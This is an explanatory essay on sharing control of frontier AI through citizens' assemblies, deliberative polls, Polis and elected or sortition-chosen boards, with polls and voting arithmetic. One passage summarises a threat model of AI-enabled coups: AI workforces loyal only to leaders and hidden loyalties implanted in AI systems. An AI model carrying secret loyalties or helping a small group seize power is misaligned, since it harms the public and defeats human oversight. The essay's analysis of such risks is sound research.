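# Public deliberation and democratically chosen boards in decisions about frontier AI

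## Who decides about frontier AI now, and what would it mean to share that control?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. The leading developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A small number of people at such companies decide how to train these models, when to release them and who may use them. Since the middle of 2026, a few officials in Washington have also taken part in these decisions.

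Researchers have proposed two main ways of sharing control over frontier AI. One is public deliberation, in which a group of people who resemble the wider population learn about a question, discuss it and give a considered judgement. The other is to change how the company's board is chosen, so that its members are elected, drawn by lottery or appointed by an elected body. Either can shift power or only add advice, depending on what the people now in charge can still do afterwards.

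### Six decisions and who makes them

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy for managing the most severe risks from their models, and these policies leave most of the high-impact decisions to a few people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives "all final decisions" to the chief executive or someone they designate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force since July 2026, has the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or release plans that follow from it.

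- What to train. Company leadership decides. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It had just suffered a security incident, and it had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be critically good at hacking. A month later, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. It is writing its own framework for this.
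- What to use inside the company. Leadership decides here too, sometimes before anyone outside knows that the model exists. OpenAI's framework covers an in-house agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) only if the agent is a substantial advance in capability. Anthropic promises to account for some in-house deployments afterwards, in its periodic risk reports.
- When to release. The chief executive decides, but the US government has shown that it can reverse the decision. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control order against Anthropic's model Fable 5 that in effect suspended access worldwide, as Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, recounts.
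- Who gets access. The company sets the terms of model access, meaning who may use, inspect or download a model and on what conditions. Officials have begun to shape those terms: in late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request.
- Which values a model follows. The company chooses the principles it trains into the model. Anthropic once asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate such principles. According to Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, it trained a research model on the result and used one clause for a model it deployed.
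- How fast to proceed. Each company sets its own pace, under pressure from rivals and politicians. On 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Earlier that autumn President Trump had threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, according to Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, shortly before company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

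There is disagreement over how far the American government now has the final say on releases. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The action against Fable came ten days later, and in July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. Sexton concludes that the White House "ultimately calls the shots".

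Both are think-tank pieces that argue for legislation. The Center for American Progress also infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI said only that the government had asked. The Fable case doesn't depend on an inference about a company's motives. Officials forced a model off the market after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. They later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

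Legislation so far leaves much of the judgement with the developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under both, developers are expected to document how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. OpenAI writes this document itself and makes the initial judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

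### Three tests of unilateral control

Control is unilateral when one person or organisation can make a decision that nobody else can block, change or reverse. Ovadya and colleagues define a unilateral authority as one that faces no meaningful checks within a given set of powers, so a chief executive might have unilateral control over training but not over the sale of the company.

Three tests show whether a procedure checks the person in charge:

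- Can that person ignore it, by deciding without waiting for its answer?
- Can they overrule it, by hearing the answer and doing something else?
- Can they abolish it, by rewriting its rules, replacing its members or closing it down?

A procedure is only advisory if the person in charge can overrule its decisions, however good the advice is. If that person can't overrule the decisions but can abolish the procedure, it does hold power, but only for as long as they tolerate it.

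OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, is an internal panel that reviews test results and safeguards before a major release and recommends what to do. Leadership makes the final decision and can overrule the panel, and OpenAI states that leadership can also decide without the panel's participation. Abolishing the panel would be nearly as easy, because leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and decides on changes to the framework itself after the panel makes a recommendation.

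OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision or order another course, so on paper the chief executive does not have unilateral control. The company as a whole comes much closer to having it. Users and citizens cannot refuse anything at any step of this procedure.

Anthropic's executives face a few more constraints. Ordinarily, the two of them decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already create, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. The board must also approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust.

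Anthropic can still rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced it with a substantially different version on 24 February 2026 and issued four more by 8 July. In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay in particular circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases, it says it "would strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary. The changes may well have been sensible, but nobody outside the company's governing bodies could have refused them.

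None of the tests measures whether a decision is wise. Anthropic's pause in November is cautious, and many people who worry about AI will welcome it, but the company can end it on its own authority. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern it, but so far the builders have made most of those choices.

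A government can also control frontier AI unilaterally. The Commerce Department overruled Anthropic when it acted against Fable. The administration has also declined to publish its framework for testing new models, so outsiders cannot tell when officials depart from it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Each would give others a way to object to the order or reverse it.

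### Sharing control is different from sharing the technology

When AI companies talk about "democratising AI", they often mean making it available to more people. *Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, identifies four ways the phrase is used.

Democratising use means making AI cheap and simple enough for a wide range of people to use. Microsoft had this in mind when it promised to build AI into every application. Democratising development means letting more people help to design, study or modify the models. More than 1,000 volunteers worked together over the course of a year to produce BLOOM, a language model that covers 46 languages. Democratising profits means sharing them more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would bind themselves in advance to donate a meaningful portion of their profits in any year when those profits exceeded a substantial share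 of world economic output, such as one per cent.

Democratising AI here means democratising its governance, by spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

These aims can conflict. A drug-discovery tool benefits a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, but other people could use it to design toxins. A well-informed public might choose to restrict such a tool, in which case the more democratic decision would give fewer people access. For this reason, Seger and colleagues put governance ahead of the other three aims. They argue that wide access has no democratic value of its own and is worth having where the people it affects would want it. They would prefer that companies say "broad accessibility" when they simply mean "available to everyone".

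A company can share its model without sharing decisions about it, as Stability AI did with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", and the company let anyone download and modify the model. Stability AI gave up some power by doing this, since a developer has little control over copies on other people's computers. But the company alone decided to release the model, and people who would have preferred a restricted release had no say.

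### Deliberation by a representative group

A deliberative process starts with a remit, which is the question participants must answer and any limits on the answer. Participants hear evidence, discuss it, and then make a decision or recommendation. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, whose members meet over several sessions and vote on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, brief them, have them discuss the issue in small groups, and then survey them again to measure how their opinions have changed. The result is a picture of informed opinion rather than a set of proposals.

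Both depend on who takes part. If organisers let anyone attend, the people who come are those with the time, the interest or a grievance. Seger and colleagues therefore consider open participation's claim to democratic legitimacy weak. The usual remedy is sortition, or choosing people by lot. Organisers typically invite a large number of people at random, then draw again among those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the final group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. The group then also includes people who would never have volunteered for a meeting on AI.

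Ovadya and colleagues favour this approach for AI partly because it can work at any scale, across borders, and in places without reliable records of who lives there. Drawing a few hundred people from many countries is difficult but possible, whereas nobody could organise a worldwide election on whether to release a model.

An assembly of this kind usually answers one question and then disbands. Unless somebody has bound the company or government in advance, it can easily ignore the assembly's recommendations.

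### Boards, and three ways to fill them

A board of directors sits at the top of a company's chain of command. It hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and is legally responsible for overseeing the business. Executives run the company day to day, and directors rely heavily on what executives tell them. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, from candidates nominated by the sitting board. A founder who holds most of the votes can therefore choose the whole board.

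A democratically chosen board would take the choice of directors away from founders, investors and sitting directors. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an elected board for OpenAI in 2016. There are three ways to fill such a board, and they produce different kinds of member.

Voters can remove elected members at the next election. But someone must first decide who may vote, which is hard for a company with users all over the world. The voters could be its staff, its users, the citizens of its home country or everyone its models affect. Sortition avoids campaigns and the parties and donors that come with them. Its members owe their seats to nobody, but the public cannot vote them out if they do badly, and they may arrive knowing little about AI or company accounts. Under appointment, an elected body such as a parliament picks the members and can look for expertise. The public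 then influences the choice through politicians, who may prefer their allies.

A board chosen in any of these ways would have standing legal powers inside the company, which an assembly normally lacks. It could demand documents, block a release and replace the chief executive. But it would be vulnerable to abolition, because whoever can amend the company's founding documents can change how its directors are chosen.

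Both OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic plans to publish a report on its progress every year. Directors can legally turn down profit for the sake of the purpose. The public doesn't elect them, though people sometimes take this legal form for a kind of public control. In Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance.

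## Why give the public a share in these decisions, and what speaks against it?

People who want the public to share control of frontier AI make four main arguments: that equals should have a say in decisions this important, that nobody should have unchecked power over others, that a diverse group judges better than a narrow one, and that AI companies need public trust. These arguments don't all support the same arrangement. Good advice might be enough to improve judgement, but advice that a chief executive can overrule does very little to check power.

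### Legitimacy and equal standing

The argument from legitimacy runs as follows:

- Some decisions about frontier AI expose everyone to serious risks and lasting changes.
- Among equals, nobody may make such decisions for everyone else without authority from a procedure in which each person counts equally.
- Founders, investors and directors get their authority from ownership and contract, not from a procedure of that kind.
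- So the public should have a share in these decisions.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* treats the value of a "fair, free, and equal" way of deciding matters of public concern as central to democracy. On this view, the procedure matters even when the outcome is good. Citizens barred from voting have a legitimate complaint even if everyone else votes wisely, and people with no say over a model's release likewise have a complaint even if its developer is careful.

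OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but the decision was reversed within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas argue that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy. Four directors had made the decision and explained it only vaguely. Landemore and Tasioulas want decision-makers at least to give reasons, and they propose citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account. But most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and a board with a better claim to represent the public might have given way under the same threat.

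In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the case for wider public participation in decisions about AI. He denies that these decisions create a demand for legitimacy that such participation would meet. He also considers participation redundant because it overlaps with existing institutions. Citizens already elect legislatures, which can regulate AI companies and set up agencies to supervise them. He further argues that participation uses up resources, such as time, and that this leads to injustices of its own. People with long shifts or small children, for example, have little time to spare. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic than involve more people in more decisions.

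His critics can answer the redundancy objection by pointing to how little the existing institutions now decide. Austin describes how the leading companies are building their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but a federal agency oversees that body and no agency would oversee the new one. On cost, *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in public spaces, recommends matching the amount of participation to the risk and comparing its cost with that of a harmful deployment. Sortition also keeps the burden small, since a few hundred people do the work and organisers can pay them.

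These replies do not refute Himmelreich's own proposal, though. The argument from legitimacy supports public control, but it would give no particular reason to prefer an assembly or an elected company board if an agency answerable to an elected parliament could block the release of a model.

### Deferring to strangers, and the question of which public

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection, on democratic grounds. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving an assembly the final decision means asking everyone else to defer to it blindly. Deliberation is meant to change members' views, so by the end they often no longer think as the wider population does. But everyone else has heard none of the evidence, did not choose the members and cannot remove them. Matching the members to the population in age or region doesn't solve this, because two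 people of the same age from the same town may still reach opposite decisions.

One reply is that people often defer to strangers. Defendants accept jury verdicts, and everyone currently defers to a few executives on when to release a model. This reply works well when assemblies are compared with the present arrangement, but less well when they are compared with a parliament, whose members voters can remove. A more promising answer is to have the assembly publish its evidence and reasons, then let a legislature or referendum confirm or reject the result. This restores the public's control but takes the final decision away from the assembly. Lafont herself would use assemblies to challenge majority opinion and start wider debates, but not to make binding decisions.

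Both sides still have to define the public. The leading developers are American or Chinese, but their models affect people everywhere. Political theorists have two standard tests for who deserves a vote. One includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, which for a frontier model could mean most people alive. The other includes only people the decision coerces, which might exclude someone in Lagos because nobody forces them to use an American chatbot.

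A worldwide assembly would represent far more of the people at risk than an assembly of Americans, who are about four per cent of humanity. But the US government could enforce an American assembly's conclusions, while a worldwide assembly would have no government to enforce its conclusions and no power over a developer in Beijing.

Giving more people than a few executives a say isn't always better for those who still have none. American voters could well favour a policy that secures an advantage for the United States and puts the risks on others, and they could do so with more authority than any company has. Anyone who relies on the argument from equal standing therefore needs some way of hearing foreigners, even if a national body makes the final decision.

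### Protection against domination

The next argument starts from an idea of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to revive. On this view, someone with a kind master is still unfree because they remain at the master's mercy.

- One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's life at will and answers to nobody for it, even if it never interferes.
- Control of sufficiently advanced AI could put a few people in that position towards everyone else.
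- Their good intentions wouldn't change this, because intentions change and leaders have successors.
- So people outside the group need the power to block or reverse what it does.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) present the most alarming version of the second premise in *AI-enabled coups*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They begin by observing that even dictators depend on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants. Those people can refuse to cooperate, and anyone plotting a coup has to worry that they will.

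AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove that dependence. Forethought identifies three ways such AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power. Leaders of an institution could make an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that others would struggle to detect. A few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities needed for a coup. The most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Established democracies would also be at risk.

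This forecast concerns AI of a certain strength, and its weakest point is probably how fully it expects such systems to replace human cooperation. A plotter might still need people to run power stations, guard data centres or accept the new regime. Even so, if there is a fair chance that one person could get this kind of power, it makes sense to let others inspect the systems and refuse permission beforehand, because they may not be able to do so afterwards.

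It is harder to explain why the public should supply that check. Forethought's list includes heads of state, so moving control from a company to a government could move the danger with it. Courts, auditors and rival branches of government could all divide power without an assembly. People chosen by lot can add some independence, because a plotter can't know in advance whom to bribe or promote.

Speed is a problem for any such body because companies make some decisions about AI in days, whereas a citizens' assembly usually needs weeks or months. An essay published by Publix describes, with evident scepticism, the common view that only the large technology companies have the know-how, resources and speed to win an AI race against undemocratic rivals. Landemore and Tasioulas answer that the speed of concentrated power also raises "the chances of making dumb decisions".

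The harm from delay depends on whether the model is already in use. If a company may not release a model until a second body agrees, a slow decision is safe, at least as far as the model's own dangers go. If the company has to withdraw a dangerous model, people remain exposed to it until the decision is made. Constitutions usually handle urgent cases by letting the executive act at once and making the order lapse unless someone else confirms it. The fear of losing a race to other developers is a separate problem, since a developer might accept a slower pace if it could rely on its rivals to do the same.

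Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Members of an oversight body would need information that attackers and competitors also want, such as how someone got round a model's safeguards. A few hundred strangers are unlikely to keep that secret. A small group with security clearance could see the details and report to the others, much as legislative committees oversee intelligence agencies. But if the company or the president grants the clearance, they can keep out members they find inconvenient, and the oversight body will depend on the people it is supposed to restrain.

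### Better judgement from diverse groups

Landemore's best-known claim is that including more people tends to produce better decisions, as long as they can talk to each other properly. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that on open-ended political questions nobody can tell beforehand whose perspective will matter, and that people who think differently are less likely to share a blind spot. A group drawn from the whole population contains more ways of thinking than a company's leadership does.

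Part of her case rests on an identity that the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. When people estimate a number, the squared error of their average guess equals the average of their individual squared errors minus the variance of their guesses:

(group's average − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − group's average)²

Suppose the true answer is 50 and three people guess 30, 60 and 75. Their average guess is 55, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The difference between 375 and 25 is 350, which is the variance of the guesses.

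The same identity makes the objection from expertise precise. Three experts who guess 48, 50 and 53 are far less diverse, and their group's squared error is about 0.1. Diversity improves a group at a given level of individual knowledge, but it can't always make up for ignorance. And if everybody has heard the same misleading briefing, the guesses will err in the same direction and the errors won't cancel. A lay group runs this risk if it learns about a model only from the company that built it.

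However, many of these decisions don't have a true answer that experts know better than others. An engineer may be able to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but engineering can't determine how large a chance is worth accepting, or in return for what. *The urban right to AI* would therefore give residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and leave technical settings to experts who work within those limits.

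*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes a more sweeping objection. It calls democratic control of large language models illusory because building them takes immense technical and organisational effort, and it compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can operate. But in most democracies, public authorities license nuclear plants and can shut them down, even though specialists run them. The comparison therefore supports the view that others can decide whether a system runs, even if it has to be run centrally.

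A group that judges well for most people can also judge badly for a few. Himmelreich warns that popular participation would produce moral oversights of its own. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024), the legal scholars Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor explain that this can happen because, although nearly everyone has an interest in freedom from harassment, a particular threat may affect only a small minority. Deliberation may reduce this problem, since members have to listen to each other, but it can also hide it, because pressure to reach a consensus makes dissenters easy to overlook. Cohen and Suzor propose contestation, which means that groups outside the process can challenge its results, including through courts and ombudsmen.

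### The companies' own interest in trust

The last argument appeals to the self-interest of AI companies, which now hold the power. They need governments to permit what they do, customers to buy it and communities to tolerate it, and all of that is easier to get from people who trust them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey reported on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. If people are more willing to accept decisions that members of the public helped to make, companies have a reason to share those decisions.

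A company that wants trust may only need to look as if it is sharing power. According to Cohen and Suzor, technology companies turned to democratic language as criticism of them grew, but have tended to keep control of the process. The company picks the topic and the question, then judges which recommendations are feasible. It can leave out whatever threatens its business, perhaps without meaning to. They cite interviews with AI practitioners that suggest commercial labs prefer quick, narrow consultations to asking the public what the problem is. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, concludes that activities convened by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics".

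A defender can reply that trust won through appearances doesn't last. A company that wants to keep the public's trust has reason to make commitments it can't easily escape, because those are the ones outsiders will believe. This is a fair point, but the incentive is strong only while trust is worth more to the company than the freedom to act as it likes. It would be weakest in a dispute over a very profitable or strategically important model, when a check would matter most. Of the four arguments, this one is the most likely to persuade an executive, but it gives the public the least security.

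These objections rule out some forms of public control, such as an assembly that gets its facts only from the company, but none of them rules out every form. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) consider eight sceptical arguments to be misconceptions, while accepting that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

### What Americans tell pollsters

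The most relevant poll, from September 2026, covered 1,502 registered voters. Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*, Semafor). The same voters ranked AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about.

Who Decides, a new organisation with a cause to promote, sponsored the poll. Its founder, Alex Bores, is a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI safety law. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a political fund financed in part by OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against Bores when he ran for Congress. The sponsorship doesn't make the result wrong, but the poll's contrast between the public and billionaires leaves out regulators, scientists and elected politicians,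 who are the main alternatives to the public as decision-makers.

Other polls had larger samples and asked about pace and safety:

- AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the results that AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents, 64 per cent of them chose the answer in the title. Another 27 per cent said that the pace was "about right" and 8 per cent that it was "too slow", according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
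- Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults whether they would support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. 86 per cent said yes and 9 per cent said no. Because the question names a cost, the answer means more than general approval of safety would. When the pollsters offered four options on pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

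Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Humans were the greater worry for 52 per cent, and AI agents for 33 per cent. This fits the argument from domination, although respondents may have been thinking of criminals rather than chief executives.

Many voters seem to worry about AI without treating it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. An election for the board of an AI company might therefore attract few voters, and organised groups could then dominate it. A body chosen by lot depends less on public enthusiasm, especially if it pays its members.

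Poll respondents tend to want experts and regulators in charge of AI. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, Americans' top three choices to determine its development were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll covered by MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Yet 39 per cent of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well. These answers fit Himmelreich's plan for more democratic agencies at least as well as a citizens' assembly.

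Polls can show that people want a say, but not that a given procedure would work. Whether an assembly works depends on whether its members understood the evidence, whether a second sample would have reached a similar conclusion, and whether the company then did anything differently. Polls also record what people think before any briefings, so they don't show what people would decide after a weekend of them. Someone who told Quinnipiac that they wanted independent safety standards has not said who should write them, or whether they would accept standards written by 150 strangers who disagreed with them.

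## How does a random sample of the public reach a decision?

A citizens' assembly takes months to organise and at least four full days to hold. *Before the Assembly*, part of a guide by DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes these assemblies, allows about two months to design the process and secure a commitment to respond, and up to two more to choose the members. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar bodies have met so far. Most follow roughly the same steps, and somebody has a chance to steer the result at each one.

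The commissioner is the government, company or other body that requests and pays for the assembly. It should hire a separate organisation, the operator, to recruit the members and run the meetings. DemocracyNext wants the operator to make the final decisions about how the process runs, and recommends an independent oversight group to settle disputes.

### From the question to the members

The commissioner usually sets the remit, which DemocracyNext advises writing as a neutral question in plain language about a defined problem. If a company asked "How should we release this model safely?", it would rule out keeping the model private before the assembly even met. Asking "Should we release this model, and if so on what conditions?" would leave that option open. The remit is probably the easiest way to steer an assembly, because members may never get to discuss an option it excludes.

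The operator then invites between 2,000 and 30,000 people at random. It needs a second lottery among those who accept because volunteers are unusual. Suppose that 40 per cent of the population have degrees, and that 5 per cent of graduates accept an invitation but only 2 per cent of everyone else. Out of 20,000 people invited, 400 graduates and 240 non-graduates volunteer, so graduates make up 63 per cent of the pool. To seat 100 members who match the population, the operator draws 40 of the graduates and 60 of the others. A graduate in the pool has a one in ten chance of a seat, and a non-graduate has a one in four chance. (A graduate who badly wanted a seat could therefore improve the odds by lying.)

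Quotas like these correct only for the traits that organisers choose to count. People who give up several weekends to discuss AI may be keener on the technology, or more afraid of it, than neighbours of the same age and education. Organisers sometimes add a quota for attitudes to the topic, but each extra quota makes it harder to find a group that meets them all. Quotas can also miss combinations of traits, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. An assembly of 100 could meet a quota of 50 women and a quota of 30 people under 30 without including any women under 30.

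The operator has the most influence at this stage because it chooses the address list, quotas and selection software. Publishing the method lets outsiders check it. The commissioner also has some influence through the budget. DemocracyNext recommends paying members for their time and covering travel and childcare. If the commissioner refuses, only people who can afford to come will take part.

### Evidence, discussion and drafting

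Before the first meeting, a group of experts with differing views prepares an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and a list of speakers. Speakers on each side should get equal time. Members question the speakers and can ask for additional ones if they think a view is missing.

A weakness of DemocracyNext's design is that the project team, which includes the commissioner's representatives, appoints the experts who prepare the evidence. If an AI company commissioned the assembly, its staff would help choose who briefs the members about its model. The company might also be the only source of some evidence, such as its safety test results. Although members can ask for another speaker, they can't request test results they don't know about.

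Members meet in small groups to discuss what they have heard, and each group reports back to the full assembly. Trained facilitators make sure everyone speaks. They can also bias the discussion, often unintentionally, when they decide which remarks to write down or when to move on.

The groups then draft recommendations and revise them several times. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* suggests showing drafts to the commissioner, who can ask for clarification. This prevents misunderstandings, but it also lets the commissioner call an unwelcome proposal unworkable before anyone has voted on it. The members should decide the final wording.

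### What a 75 per cent threshold does

Members vote on each recommendation separately. In DemocracyNext's procedure, it needs 75 to 80 per cent support to go into the final report.

That is a demanding rule. Suppose that 60 per cent of the population would back a proposal after hearing the evidence, and treat each member as an independent random draw. In a group of 40, the proposal needs 30 votes. The chance of getting them is the sum, for every k from 30 to 40, of

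C(40, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of 40. The sum is about 3.5 per cent. In a group of 100 the proposal needs 75 votes, and the chance drops to 0.12 per cent. The same calculation for other levels of support gives:

| Support in the population | Chance of passing, group of 40 | Chance of passing, group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.5% | 0.12% |
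| 75% | 58% | 55% |
| 80% | 84% | 91% |

A larger group matches the population more closely, so chance affects the result less. Under simple majority rule, the proposal with 60 per cent support would pass 87 per cent of the time in a group of 40 and 97 per cent of the time in a group of 100.

The table can also be used to estimate how often a second sample would reach a different conclusion. When true support is right at the threshold, two assemblies of 40 would disagree nearly half the time, even if both heard identical evidence. Real members also influence each other, which probably makes results vary even more.

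A high voting threshold favours the default, meaning whatever happens if no proposal passes. If a company may release a model unless the assembly recommends against it, a restriction with 60 per cent support will almost always fail and the company will go ahead. If the company needs the assembly's approval, a release with 60 per cent support will almost always fail. Whoever sets the default may therefore influence the outcome more than any member of the assembly.

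After the vote, the assembly publishes its reasons. Involve's *Collective decision making*, part of a British standard for assemblies, says this is essential and also recommends a minority report where there are dissenting opinions. The commissioner then replies in public. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* says the reply should list which recommendations the commissioner will carry out and justify each refusal, followed by a progress report three months after the assembly and every six months after that. This advice does not require the commissioner to accept any of the recommendations.

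### Do people change their minds?

A deliberative poll surveys participants before and after they discuss an issue, instead of having them draft proposals and vote on them. In the version that the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, moderators don't share their opinions, and participants don't have to reach agreement. Organisers typically compare any change in participants' opinions with the change in a control group, since news during the same period could also have changed people's opinions.

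*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) cites earlier work showing that participants often change their policy preferences substantially and learn more about the issue. It also describes a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by video, or to use a Stanford platform on which software manages the discussion. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, where technology was more of an obstacle, had mostly similar results. Gelauff and his co-authors developed the platform, so they have an interest in this result, but other researchers led both trials. If the result holds up, an international sample could deliberate about AI without travelling.

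A change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement. Members of a group might drift towards each other's views, push each other towards an extreme, or defer to richer and better-educated members. *Deliberative Distortions?* looked for these effects in 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls, and found none of them to be strong or routine. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests a more encouraging reason for changes of opinion, that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments. Its evidence is an association, so it doesn't establish that the arguments caused the changes.

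These findings help the case for deliberation, but they also strengthen Lafont's objection that members stop thinking as the wider public does.

### Mapping opinion online with Polis

Polis is open-source software that lets thousands of people take part in a consultation without meeting. A participant sees one short statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can add statements but cannot reply to them, which leaves little room for trolling. The software then sorts participants into two to five opinion groups by their votes and searches for statements that appeal to every group.

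To find them it uses a score called group-informed consensus. For each group, take

(agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiply the results together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted yet.

Suppose a consultation has one group of 300 people who broadly favour open release of AI models and another of 100 who broadly oppose it, and everyone votes on two statements:

- "Anyone should be able to download this model" wins 270 of the 300 and 20 of the 100. Its score is 271/302 × 21/102, or about 0.18.
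- "Outside researchers should test this model before anyone can download it" wins 195 of the 300 and 60 of the 100. Its score is 196/302 × 61/102, or about 0.39.

The testing statement wins easily, even though it has fewer supporters (255) than the download statement (290). *Group Informed Consensus*, from the organisation behind Polis (the Computational Democracy Project), presents this as protection against the tyranny of the majority, because a small, united group can keep a statement from scoring highly.

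But the score depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it had split the same 400 people into two groups of 200, with supporters of each statement spread evenly between them, the download statement would have won by about 0.52 to 0.40. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) recalculated the groups for 112 Polis conversations from their final votes. In 42 of them, he got a different number of groups than Polis had reported. He claims that a convener shouldn't treat the reported groups as a plain fact about the public, though he doesn't claim that his own numbers are better.

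The convener and the developer can steer the result in other ways. Conveners wrote a median of 23 opening statements per conversation in the 119 conversations Gelauff studied. In about half of those conversations, participants saw new statements only after a moderator had approved them. Participants never learn whether a moderator rejected theirs. The software chooses which statement to show next. Its formula is intended to give a statement that everyone supports 121 times the weight of one that everyone opposes after ten votes, other things being equal. A bug turned this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

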